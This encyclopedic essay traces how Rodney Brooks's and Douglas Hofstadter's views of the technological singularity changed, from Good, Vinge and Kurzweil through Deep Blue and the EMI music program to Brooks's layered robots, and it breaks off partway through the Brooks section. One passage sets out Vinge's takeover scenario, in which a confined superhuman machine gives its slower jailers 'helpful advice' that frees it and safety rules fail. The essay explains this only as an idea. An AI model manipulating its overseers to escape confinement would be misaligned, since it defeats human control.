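# Rodney Brooks, Douglas Hofstadter and their changing views of the singularity

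## The two scientists and the separate claims within the singularity

The technological singularity is a forecast that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence, after which the past will be no guide to the future. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, have discussed this and related forecasts for decades, and both have changed their public positions. Around 2000, Brooks forecast that people would merge with machines. He later became a prominent critic of singularity forecasts and of warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. Hofstadter long doubted that machines would soon rival people, but since 2023 he has said publicly that AI terrifies him. Their cases are also relevant to a dispute over whether AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, grew out of mainstream science or futurist subcultures.

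Brooks studied pure mathematics at the Flinders University of South Australia and took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981. He held research posts at Carnegie Mellon and MIT and a faculty post at Stanford before joining the MIT faculty in 1984, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. He directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), until 2007. Running one of the main laboratories in the field whose future he forecasts places him in the scientific establishment. His best-known research is behaviour-based robotics, in which intelligent action comes from layers of simple links between sensing and acting, without a central model of the world. He has also spent much of his career selling robots. He co-founded iRobot in 1990, ran Rethink Robotics from 2008 to 2018, and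 is now chief technology officer of Robust AI. He won the Computers and Thought Award, an early-career prize in AI, in 1991, and was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, according to the academy's *Rodney A. Brooks*. He began graduate work in AI in January 1976 and counts fifty years in the field in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

Hofstadter, the son of the physicist Robert Hofstadter, took a mathematics degree at Stanford in 1965 and a doctorate in physics at the University of Oregon in 1975, as Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Douglas Hofstadter* records. His doctoral work produced a pattern that physicists now call the Hofstadter butterfly. Four years later he published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference that won a Pulitzer Prize. He is a distinguished professor of cognitive science at Indiana University, where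 he directs the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition. Indiana Daily Student's *Eyes not on the prize* (2007) explained that he may choose his department and change it as his interests move. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Douglas R. Hofstadter* says he was elected in 2009 and lists him under neurosciences, within the biological sciences.

Hofstadter is an establishment figure by his chair and honours, but for most of his career he has been an outsider to the research that produced today's AI. James Somers profiled him for *The Atlantic* in 2013, and The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes the profile's main point that after 1979 the field turned to making machines perform by any means that worked, while Hofstadter went on asking how people think. Early in his career he had decided that he wanted no part in "passing off some fancy program's behavior for intelligence",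 in a passage reprinted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. The field neglected him in turn. Somers found no mention of him in the more than 1,000 pages of the standard textbook, *AI: A Modern Approach*, as Books, Inq.'s *Whatever happened to Douglas Hofstader?* (2013) also notes. David Ferrucci, a sympathetic engineer who led IBM's question-answering system Watson, told Somers that people in AI constantly underestimate what goes on in the human brain, but The New Atlantis quotes him as having "mixed feelings" about going to study it. Hofstadter judges machines as a theorist of mind, whereas Brooks built machines and managed the people who built them.

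### Three definitions, and two neighbouring ideas

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism behind most singularity forecasts. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the concept to a paper he published in 1965, though Good did not use the word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good (1959) had sketched the same loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, and expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines once it began.

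Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its name and the idea that it limits what we can foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes it as the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge (2005) later explained that the word is an analogy from mathematics and physics, meaning that some regularity breaks down and what lies beyond is harder to know, but nothing has to become infinite.

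Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition and reading machines for the blind, popularized the singularity and loosened its definition. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and so deep in its effects that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil derives this from exponential growth across many technologies, above all computing, and calculates that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The book also forecasts human-level machine intelligence by 2029, a date his publisher repeats in the front matter of the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the web forum LessWrong, objects that this definition is vaguer than the older usage. The objection is fair, because Kurzweil's definition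 requires only a fast enough rate of change, whereas Good's argument requires a machine that can design machines, so doubts about Kurzweil's growth curves do not refute Good's argument.

Merger is the forecast that people will take machine parts into their bodies and brains until the line between human and robot disappears. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, describes the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence. He expects it to come about through robots the size of blood cells that enter the brain through its capillaries and interact with neurons. For Vinge, close links between people and computers are one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, along with AI, computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the brain. But a person could also forecast merger without a singularity. Kurzweil's own examples of its beginnings are cochlear implants for deaf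 people and brain implants for Parkinson's disease, and someone could expect such devices to spread for centuries without any runaway growth in intelligence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the phrase "mind children" for intelligent machines seen as humanity's descendants. In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Hofstadter glossed the phrase as "our evolutionary successors" and asked whether they would count as "us" in the way that biological great-great-grandchildren would (Horgan 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). Unlike a merger, in which people carry on in altered form, this idea has machines take over from people, quickly or slowly. The name invites people to feel a parent's pride in the machines. It doesn't specify when they would take over or imply an intelligence explosion.

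### Five claims that can come apart

The term "singularity" covers at least five claims, and a person can hold or give up each one separately. The table shows where Good, Vinge and Kurzweil stood on each.

| Claim | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines are possible | Yes | Very probably, though he left room for the sceptics | Yes |
| They will come soon | More likely than not before 2000 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level machines by 2029, the singularity before mid-century |
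| They will improve themselves rapidly | Yes, by designing their successors | Yes, perhaps beyond any hope of control | Yes, within a steep but continuous growth of all technology |
| The outcome would be good or bad | Utopia or extermination | Possibly human extinction, possibly worse | "Neither utopian nor dystopian", with large gains in health and lifespan |
| People could keep control | Perhaps, if the machine is docile enough to tell them how | Confinement will fail, but people can influence the starting conditions | People become part of the new intelligence |

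A workshop in August 1992 shows that people can accept the first claim without accepting the second. The computer company Thinking Machines held it to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on hardware other than brains, but disagreed about how much hardware it would take. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, so the machines of 1992 might have been too weak by a factor of ten billion. Members of this last group could believe that thinking machines were possible and still expect never to see one. People can also doubt the first claim in different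 ways. Kurzweil's route requires people to understand the brain well enough to copy its methods, and his prologue names Hofstadter as someone who had wondered whether human brains are too weak to understand themselves. That weakness could stop people from building a thinking machine this way even if such a machine is possible.

The third claim concerns the speed of change after the threshold, not the threshold's date. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He placed both Kurzweil and Moravec among those who described soft takeoffs. He also described how the explosion could fail to happen if the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by a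 fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware yields only linear growth in what software can do. Machines might still pass human level, but their abilities would not grow explosively. Vinge thought a singularity more likely than this outcome, but called it "not at all a sure thing".

The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an intelligence explosion but said it did not know when it would come. It also refused to predict whether the result would be good or bad, arguing that a fixed result would leave nothing to work for. It warned that machines indifferent to people, rather than resentful of them, might use the scarce resources humans need to survive for other purposes.

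On the last claim, Vinge disagreed with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. By Vinge's account, Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and saw it as a threat to the human order, but thought that people could surround such machines with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge compared a confined machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set him free. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build an unrestricted one. If Vinge was right, the likely outcome is takeover, in which machines displace people from control of the world, whether by force or just by being more capable.

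The five claims are logically separate, but in practice a change in one belief can lead to changes in others. A faster takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes, and Vinge, who saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. Someone who trusts the machines to be kind may not much care who is in control. A change in one belief can also look like a change in all five.

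Maria, an invented engineer, tells a newspaper in 2005 that machines as clever as people are possible, that they would soon build cleverer ones, and that people would lose control of them and suffer for it. She also says that all this is three hundred years away, and the newspaper prints only her advice to stop worrying. In 2025 she thinks it is twenty years away and says that she cannot sleep. She has changed only the date and still holds her other four beliefs, but readers who remember the first article conclude that a sceptic has become a believer.

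The following sections apply the same test to each of Brooks's and Hofstadter's main statements between 1979 and late 2026, identifying which of the five claims it concerns and whether he had earlier said otherwise. Silence about a claim does not count as a change, because a writer who attacks one claim in an essay may still hold the other four. A change of mood is also not enough to show which view changed, because fear can come from expecting an earlier date, expecting a worse outcome, or losing confidence in an old timetable without having a new one.

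## Hofstadter's theory of mind and his doubts about the singularity, 1979 to 2008

Hofstadter doubted the singularity even though he believed that machines could, in principle, think. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he tried to explain how a self could arise from matter that has none. His explanation depends on how the matter is organized, not on its chemistry, so a computer with the right organization would have a self too. But in 1979 and for nearly three decades afterwards, his theory of thinking led him to doubt that anyone would build such a computer soon. When a chess computer and a music program later did things that he had expected only a mind to do, he had to ask how much of the theory he could keep.

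### Strange loops and fluid concepts

A strange loop is a path that moves only up or only down through the levels of a system, yet returns to where it started. Hofstadter found examples in the work of all three men named in the title of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Each repetition of a canon in Bach's *Musical Offering* ends a whole tone higher than it began, so after six repetitions the canon is back in its original key, an octave higher. In M. C. Escher's print *Drawing Hands*, two hands draw each other. Hofstadter's argument relies mostly on the example from the logician Kurt Gödel.

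Gödel showed that a formal system of arithmetic can express claims about itself, even though its rules deal only with numbers. He gave every formula in the system its own code number, so that a statement about formulas, such as "this formula has no proof", corresponds to a statement about numbers, which arithmetic can express. He then used the code to build a formula that, once decoded, states that it has no proof in the system. If the system could prove this formula, the formula would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove it, so the formula is true.

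Hofstadter thought that something similar happens in a brain. A neuron fires according to physical laws and stands for nothing on its own, but large patterns of firing can stand for things such as dogs or a particular friend. He called these patterns symbols. A creature with a rich enough stock of symbols will have one for itself. That self-symbol affects what the creature does, its actions change its experience, and the experience alters the self-symbol. Hofstadter thought this loop is what makes an "I". In *Chapter Two*, a profile of Hofstadter, Horgan describes a series of such loops, from particles through genes and neurons up to concepts and meaning.

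Video feedback roughly illustrates the idea. For *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, Scientific American's review of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, the reviewer pointed a webcam at the screen displaying its video and saw a long corridor of screens within screens. But a camera has no symbols, so nothing in that loop represents the camera, and Hofstadter would not say it has a self.

Hofstadter argued that computers could think flexibly even though they follow fixed rules, because neurons follow fixed rules as well. Flexibility can appear at a higher level when very many rigid events interact, and when some rules change others. His best-known illustration is an ant colony. Each ant responds to simple cues from its neighbours, but across the colony, workers go where they are needed. In one of the book's dialogues, an anteater converses with a colony as if with a person.

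If this reply is right, machine intelligence is possible in principle, but building it looks like an enormous task. If concepts emerge from the interaction of small rigid parts, programmers cannot write the concepts in directly. They have to organize the parts so that concepts with blurred, adjustable edges emerge, and in 1979 nobody knew how to do that.

The book also uses puzzles by the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard to show what such concepts would have to do. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find what the left-hand pictures share and the right-hand ones lack. The difference may be the size of the shapes, their number, or whether one is inside another. The puzzle gives no hint, so the solver has to keep trying new descriptions of the pictures until one is useful. Hofstadter placed this skill very near the core of intelligence.

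He later studied the same skill in tiny puzzles about letters. In one, which Kim gives in *Doug Hofstadter*, abc changes to abd, and the solver must decide what xyz should change to. The natural rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but z has no next letter. One could go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya, or copy the d and answer xyd. A more satisfying answer is wyz. The solver notices that z ends the alphabet as a begins it, and so reverses the rule, replacing the first letter with the one before it. To find this answer, a person has to give up a description that seemed to work and change two linked ideas together, "last" to "first" and "next" to "previous".

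Hofstadter came to believe that nearly all thinking is analogy of this kind, and that reasoning and problem-solving are peripheral. If he was right, a program that was very good at search and deduction had hardly begun to think. Most of AI's successes in 1979 were in search and deduction, so they gave him little reason to expect human-level machines. In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*, Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008) asked whether he had once thought such machines were imminent. He said that he certainly had not, and referred them to the book's nineteenth chapter.

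In that chapter, Hofstadter also asked whether AI programs would ever become "superintelligent" and answered that he didn't know. He was unsure that people could understand or relate to such a program, or even that the concept made sense. He did not go nearly as far as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but he did not reject it either.

Hofstadter was firmer about whether machines could think at all. In his May 1981 dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, three students discuss Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation. Sandy, who defends the test, explains that Turing based it on a party game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in separate rooms and tries to work out which is which. The test depends only on what the hidden player can say, so the player could be made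 of anything.

### The chess forecast and Deep Blue

The nineteenth chapter closes with ten questions about the future of AI and Hofstadter's guesses at the answers. One is whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. Hofstadter guessed not. Some programs might one day beat anyone at chess, he wrote, but they would have general intelligence and be "just as temperamental as people". If invited to play, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

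Hofstadter based the guess on what he had read about chess players. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters see the board as meaningful groups of pieces and rarely think of bad moves, but do not look much further ahead than weaker players. Hofstadter concluded that great chess depends on perception, which in his theory draws on the whole mind. He had also noticed that people kept forecasting a computer champion within ten years, and that ten years later one still seemed at least ten years away. This was his original example of Hofstadter's Law, which is that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's Law.

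IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. According to Cope (1999), it held its own for a few games but then met situations that its store of earlier masters' games did not cover. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch by three and a half games to two and a half. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Hofstadter had allowed that a program might beat everyone at chess, but he had wrongly expected that such a program would be able to do other things too.

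He had already begun to revise his view in February 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it did not. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He thus kept his theory of intelligence but stopped counting chess as a test of it.

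This response was reasonable. Deep Blue could not have solved a Bongard puzzle or talked about poetry, so its victory did not show that general intelligence was near. But one could say the same after every success in AI, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* itself repeats the joke that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. Hofstadter had expected computers to master chess only once they had general intelligence, because chess seemed to need the whole mind. After Deep Blue's victory, he could no longer be sure that other abilities would require general intelligence either.

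In the autumn of 1997, Hofstadter, then a visiting scholar at Stanford, invited proponents and critics to public symposia on whether AI programs reproduced human thought or used tricks that led to similar results. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* described him as a vocal critic of several major AI projects who had nevertheless found areas where programs gave "amazingly human-like results". The first meeting, on chess and go, was to include the computer scientist Monroe Newborn, arguing that programs such as Deep Blue do think, and Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and former captain of the US Chess Olympic team who had written critically about computer chess. Later meetings covered stories, jokes and music, the subject Hofstadter cared about most.

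### Listening to a computer's Chopin

In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that computers would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. He expected "forgeries" first, shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music. He thought a program that could move people as Bach does would have to live in the world and know joy and loneliness. Some people had suggested that a twenty-dollar music box might soon produce the pieces Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer. Hofstadter replied that this was "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He looks back on that reply a quarter of a century later in *Sounds Like Bach*.

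In the early 1980s, David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began to write a program that imitated composers. The Independent reported that he had writer's block and wanted a way to analyse his own music. He recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* that when he moved on to Bach and others, his only purpose was to understand what style is. He named the program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, pronounced "Emmy".

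EMI cuts up a composer's works and reassembles the fragments into a new piece. Cope's *Recombinant Music* places this in a tradition that includes the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart, in which players could combine the parts in many ways and still get acceptable music. EMI looks for structures that recur in a composer's output and follows rules about which fragments may go together. Hofstadter reduced these rules to two: each voice must flow from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment must come at a similar place in the new piece as in its original. He compared them to the two constraints on a jigsaw piece, which has to fit its neighbours in shape and make sense in the picture. Each constraint is weak alone, but together they rule out most bad arrangements.

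In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin in one of Cope's books. He writes in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he had played all of Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas dozens of times and was certain that nobody could fool him about Chopin. He played the piece through several times at the piano. He noticed a few small glitches, but the music seemed new, slightly nostalgic and a little Polish, and it did not feel empty. Hearing it shook him, though a description of the program would not have impressed him, because its principles struck him as neither new nor especially promising. He lectured on EMI around the United States and Canada over the next few months and was surprised that hardly anyone else felt threatened.

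In most of these lectures he tested the audience. He told them they would hear a handful of short pieces for two voices, at least one by Bach and at least one by EMI in Bach's style, and asked them to vote on which was which. Usually about two thirds identified the real Bach, and the more sophisticated listeners were not reliably among them. With only two pieces to choose between, an audience would get this result if one listener in three could tell them apart and the rest guessed.

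In October 1997 Hofstadter presided over a contest at the University of Oregon. *Silicon Bach* (1998) reproduces George Johnson's report on it for *The New York Times*. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces, one by Bach, one by the program EMI and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience decided that Larson's piece, a two-part invention, was the computer's and that EMI's was genuine Bach. Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people. The Stanford Channel's *Musical Composition Part 4* records that the Stanford symposium the following month included a two-hour concert at which the audience voted on unlabelled works by EMI and by famous composers.

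The most striking vote took place at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?* dates it to 1999. This time the audience heard one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty took EMI's for the real one. One listener wrote afterwards that the first piece, which was in fact Chopin's, had charm but lacked his inventiveness, and that the second was "clearly the genuine Chopin". Kala Pierson, a student who had also guessed wrong, wrote to Hofstadter about a "collective gasp" when he announced the answer.

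These were not controlled experiments. Hofstadter and his hosts used a few pieces at a time, and a human pianist supplied the phrasing that listeners may have heard as feeling. The pieces were also short, and EMI was less convincing in longer passages. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded to him like Bach, but twenty or thirty seconds did not make sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. Linda Burman-Hall, who had played EMI's imitation of a Mozart concerto, found the program better at restrained composers such as Mozart than at unpredictable ones such as Beethoven. But the votes did show that people with decades of training could mistake the program's work for a great composer's, which was what mattered to Hofstadter.

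His longest discussion of EMI is the 2002 essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—and Doing My Best Not to Flinch". He described three conclusions he feared he might have to draw, both there and in "Sounds Like Bach". One was that Chopin was much shallower than he had thought, a fluent craftsman without great depth of feeling. Another was that music in general was much shallower, and the worst was that the human mind was too. In that case, a few chips with no experience of living or dying could do the work of the brain's hundred billion neurons and produce art as powerful as any in history.

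Hofstadter had long been convinced that people are machines of a kind, and he was careful to say that this did not worry him. He was upset by the thought that mechanisms "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than the biological ones might be enough to produce music that moved him deeply. The less machinery a mind's achievements require, the sooner someone will build it, so his worry was also about timing.

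The three conclusions do not follow from EMI as directly as Hofstadter feared. EMI recombined music that Chopin had written, so some of the depth that listeners heard may have been Chopin's own. Hofstadter saw this and took some comfort in the program's inability to create a style of its own. He was less reassured when he wondered how far human composers also work by combining borrowed phrases. Cope said that in his informal trials, people who heard EMI's music without knowing its source were plainly moved, but denied it once he told them. He concluded that much of the meaning of a piece lies in the listener. If so, a listener's emotional response is weak evidence of whether the composer, human or program, has depth.

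The 1979 forecast had also left room for forgeries, so EMI did not strictly refute it. But EMI did refute Hofstadter's unstated assumption that he would hear the difference. He told Johnson that the program left him "baffled and troubled", and in "Sounds Like Bach" he wrote that after several years he still had no clear resolution.

### Who will be "we"?

Hofstadter had begun to think about machines as humanity's successors before he heard of EMI. In his 2025 interview with Horgan, he recalled writing an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" in about 1993. In it he asked whether Moravec's mind children would count as "us". He set the question 500 years in the future, though he later brought it closer.

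Hofstadter's theory of the self raises the question of whether intelligent machines would be people's descendants or their replacements. If an "I" is a pattern, then people's descendants need not share their biology, and a machine with the right patterns might have as good a claim to be one of "us" as a great-great-grandchild. But a machine might also be an "I" without being anything like a person, and then it would be a replacement. Hofstadter took both possibilities seriously enough to write an essay about them in 1993, before later shocks made the question seem more immediate.

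On 1 April 2000 Hofstadter ran a public symposium at Stanford, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", with Kurzweil, Moravec, the computer scientist Bill Joy and others. According to the announcement, which Engelbart (2000) passed on in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Kurzweil and Moravec had each published a book in 1999 forecasting that computers would overtake people both intellectually and spiritually. The books were "not the works of crackpots", and national newspapers and magazines had reviewed them, often favourably, but their scenarios resembled science fiction. Hofstadter wanted experts to examine those scenarios in public.

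Hofstadter told the audience of 700 or 800 that he had organized the day for selfish reasons, because he was looking for a theory that would make sense of it all, according to The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). He also said he had stacked the panel by leaving out people who think that only a biological brain can be intelligent, because he wanted to debate what would follow if machines could think. Two cartoons showed his opinion of them. In one, a fish scoffs at the idea of life out of water while a frog hops onto the land. In the other, a scientist scoffs at the idea of thought in silicon while a robot from the year 2150 walks by.

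Among the speakers, Kurzweil and Moravec expected rapid progress. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, thought nobody would get far without a much better theory of intelligence, and John Koza, who invented genetic programming, also expected progress to be slow. At the end, Hofstadter said he had heard nothing that supplied the theory he was hoping for.

### Taking Kurzweil seriously, 2005 to 2008

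Hofstadter went on to raise the subject with other scientists in "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", his chapter in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005). The academic volume also had chapters by Koza and by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Kurzweil and Moravec based their dates on growth of this kind. Many of the other contributors specialised in artificial evolution, in which programs vary and compete, so Hofstadter had chosen readers who could judge some of the singularity's technical premises. A blogger who wrote up the Singularity Summit of May 2006, in *Is the singularity near?*, described the chapter as a discussion of Hofstadter's philosophical reservations and called him "one of the less hostile skeptics".

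Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and the Singularity Institute announced that summit in a press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Hofstadter spoke second, after Kurzweil, and again brought his own cartoons. According to *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), he used them to attack Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* summarizes a talk in which he doubted the short timescales, the promises of immortality and the "hockey-stick" curves. He also worried that mainstream scientists were ignoring the core ideas and had not produced serious arguments against them. The blogger thought his best point was the need for much more rigorous discussion.

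One of Hofstadter's arguments was about the mathematics of growth. Kurzweil liked to say that technology was approaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, where slow growth becomes explosive. According to a reader's recollection in the Hacker News thread *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (msg, 2008), Hofstadter objected that an exponential curve has no knee. If a quantity doubles every two years, a graph of any twenty-year period has the same shape as a graph of any other once the vertical scale is adjusted. Where the curve seems to bend depends on where the graph ends and how tall it is drawn. The reader thought the attack on Kurzweil was a little unfair. Hofstadter's objection is correct, but it refutes only the claim that the curve marks a special date.

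Hofstadter also discussed the singularity in an interview with *American Scientist*, parts of which appear in the LessWrong discussion *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn't doing everything*. He called the books by Kurzweil and Moravec an "intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and said the two were hard to separate because both men were clever. He got involved in a world he found unsavoury because of this difficulty. When an acquaintance asked why *I Am a Strange Loop* left the singularity out, he answered that it "sort of disgusts" him. He found the whole subject murky, but thought there was some chance that parts of the forecast would come true, though he would not say when. He admitted that he had not expected a program as dull as Deep Blue to defeat the world champion, or a car to drive itself across the desert so soon.

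Hofstadter's fullest statement of these years is his conversation with Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, who interviewed him in September 2007 and published the English text the following June. They asked whether he still believed that intelligent machines would come. He was not sure, but supposed they would eventually, and hoped not to be around to see it. He said he would have been "extremely upset" if the field had come close to human intelligence within thirty years, because that would have suggested that human minds are not deep. He enjoyed laughing at the inflexible programs that he and his doctoral students wrote, because their mistakes reminded him how subtle the mind is. He thought the people who expected quick success were the real pessimists, because they had such a low opinion of the human mind.

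The interviewers also asked about uploading. In Kurzweil's version, the tiny robots that he expected to enter the brain would record its wiring and send the data to a computer that simulates every neuron. Nobody would need to understand the mind, because the copy would reproduce the wiring. Hofstadter could not object to this in principle, because he holds that a soul is a pattern and exists wherever that pattern exists in fine enough detail. He rejected the phrase "mere simulation", saying that a simulation differs from the real thing only by degree. He pointed out that he had imagined something very similar to uploading in a story where a person works through a huge book that records Einstein's brain.

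So Hofstadter attacked the forecast in other ways. He said that Kurzweil was terrified of death and that this clouded his scientific judgement. He also said that a soul on its own would go mad without a complex world and other souls around it, though he conceded that Kurzweil had an answer in virtual worlds with plenty of company. Such a future, he said, would be "the end of humanity as we know it" and would end human life. He doubted that it would come for a very long time. Asked how long, he answered "Centuries, at least", then added that he didn't know and was no futurologist.

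One of these arguments also applies to Hofstadter. If Kurzweil's longing for immortality is a reason to doubt his early dates, then Hofstadter's longing for the mind to be deep is a reason to doubt his late ones. He said he had never wanted AI to succeed within a few decades. His theory gave him independent reasons to expect a long wait, but the two forecasts he based on it most directly, about chess and music, both overestimated how far machines were from human performance.

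### The five claims in 2008

By 2008 Hofstadter had long accepted the first of the five claims, that human-level machines are possible. His theory implied it, and he had left people who denied it off his panel in 2000. He disagreed with Kurzweil most clearly about the second claim, that such machines would come soon. He rejected it, but with limited confidence. He withdrew his guess of "centuries" in the next sentence, and he had told *American Scientist* that he had no real prediction to offer.

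Hofstadter had doubts about rapid self-improvement but no settled view. In 1979 he did not know whether superintelligence made sense as a concept. In 2006 he attacked the smooth curves Kurzweil used to derive his dates, and in 2007 he complained that Kurzweil treated technological progress as inevitable. None of this addresses Good's argument. Hofstadter seems to have recognized this, since he was asking other scientists for serious arguments against the core ideas.

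Hofstadter used his strongest language about the outcome, calling Kurzweil's vision repugnant, selfish and greedy, and saying that it gave him "the creeps". These were reasons to hope the forecast was wrong, but he did not present them as evidence against it. He agreed with Kurzweil that the change would transform human life completely, but disagreed about whether anyone should welcome it. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines and carry on as patterns in computers. Hofstadter's own theory allowed that the patterns would be the same people, but he objected that a world of such patterns would no longer be a human one.

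Another reader in the Hacker News thread thought this inconsistent, because Hofstadter had stopped eating any animals out of respect for their smaller souls but showed no such sympathy for artificial minds and even celebrated slow progress towards them. The criticism has some force, because a theory in which souls don't depend on their material gives no reason to prefer biological ones. But a person can grant that machines would have souls and still grieve at the end of humanity, much as someone can respect a foreign people and not want them to replace their own. Hofstadter had asked in his 1993 essay which of these attitudes was right, and in 2007 he still had no argument that settled it.

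Hofstadter said very little about the fifth claim, that people could keep control. He did not discuss whether anyone could confine a superhuman machine or build one that would obey, and he did not consider a hostile takeover. When he spoke of the end of human life, he was thinking of people who chose to become software, and in 1993 he had imagined successors that people might regard as their children.

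Between 1979 and 2008, Hofstadter gave up his belief that great chess requires general intelligence, and lost his confidence that only a feeling creature could write music that moved him. He still thought that machines would one day think, and that this was far off, but he had become much more explicit about disliking the prospect. He already expected human-level machines to end human life as he knew it, so he was relatively calm only because he thought they were far off, though he had never claimed to know when they would arrive.

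## Brooks's robots and his forecast of a human-machine merger, 1986 to 2008

Like Hofstadter, Rodney Brooks believed that people are machines of a kind, but he came to the question of humanity's successors by trying to build robots that could cross a room. As a graduate student at Stanford he befriended Hans Moravec, who later wrote of intelligent machines as mind children. Moravec was then living in his laboratory and speculating about sky hooks and robots shaped like trees, according to Kurzweil (2002) in *Review of Flesh and Machines*. Brooks called him a true eccentric and "a tremendous influence on my life", as quoted in Bortz's *Review of Flesh and Machines*. Yet Brooks became known for rejecting the way Moravec and most other roboticists designed their machines, and by 2000 he had also rejected the idea that robots would replace people.

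### A robot that avoids, wanders and explores

In the mid-1980s most roboticists divided a robot's control program by function, as Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. A sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, a planning system decided what to do, and an execution system did it. Nobody could run the robot until every part existed, and a change to one part often forced changes in its neighbours. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the program by behaviour instead. He built a complete system for one simple behaviour, debugged it and never altered it again. Then he added a layer for a more ambitious behaviour. This layer could read signals from the one below and override them when necessary.

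Brooks's test robot was about 30 inches high, with two cameras and a ring of twelve sonar sensors. It sent its readings by radio to a computer that did most of the processing.

The lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything. It treated every object the sonar detected as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance. One program added up these pushes, and another drove the robot away when the total was large enough. A third stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until somebody approached. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

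Brooks then added a layer that made the robot wander. About every ten seconds, one program picked a new heading, and another treated that heading as a pull and combined it with the pushes from nearby objects, so the robot went roughly the chosen way but curved around obstacles. The wandering layer's commands replaced those of the older program that moved the robot away from objects. When the wandering layer sent nothing, the older commands took effect again, so a fault in a higher layer made the robot less capable but left it able to avoid collisions.

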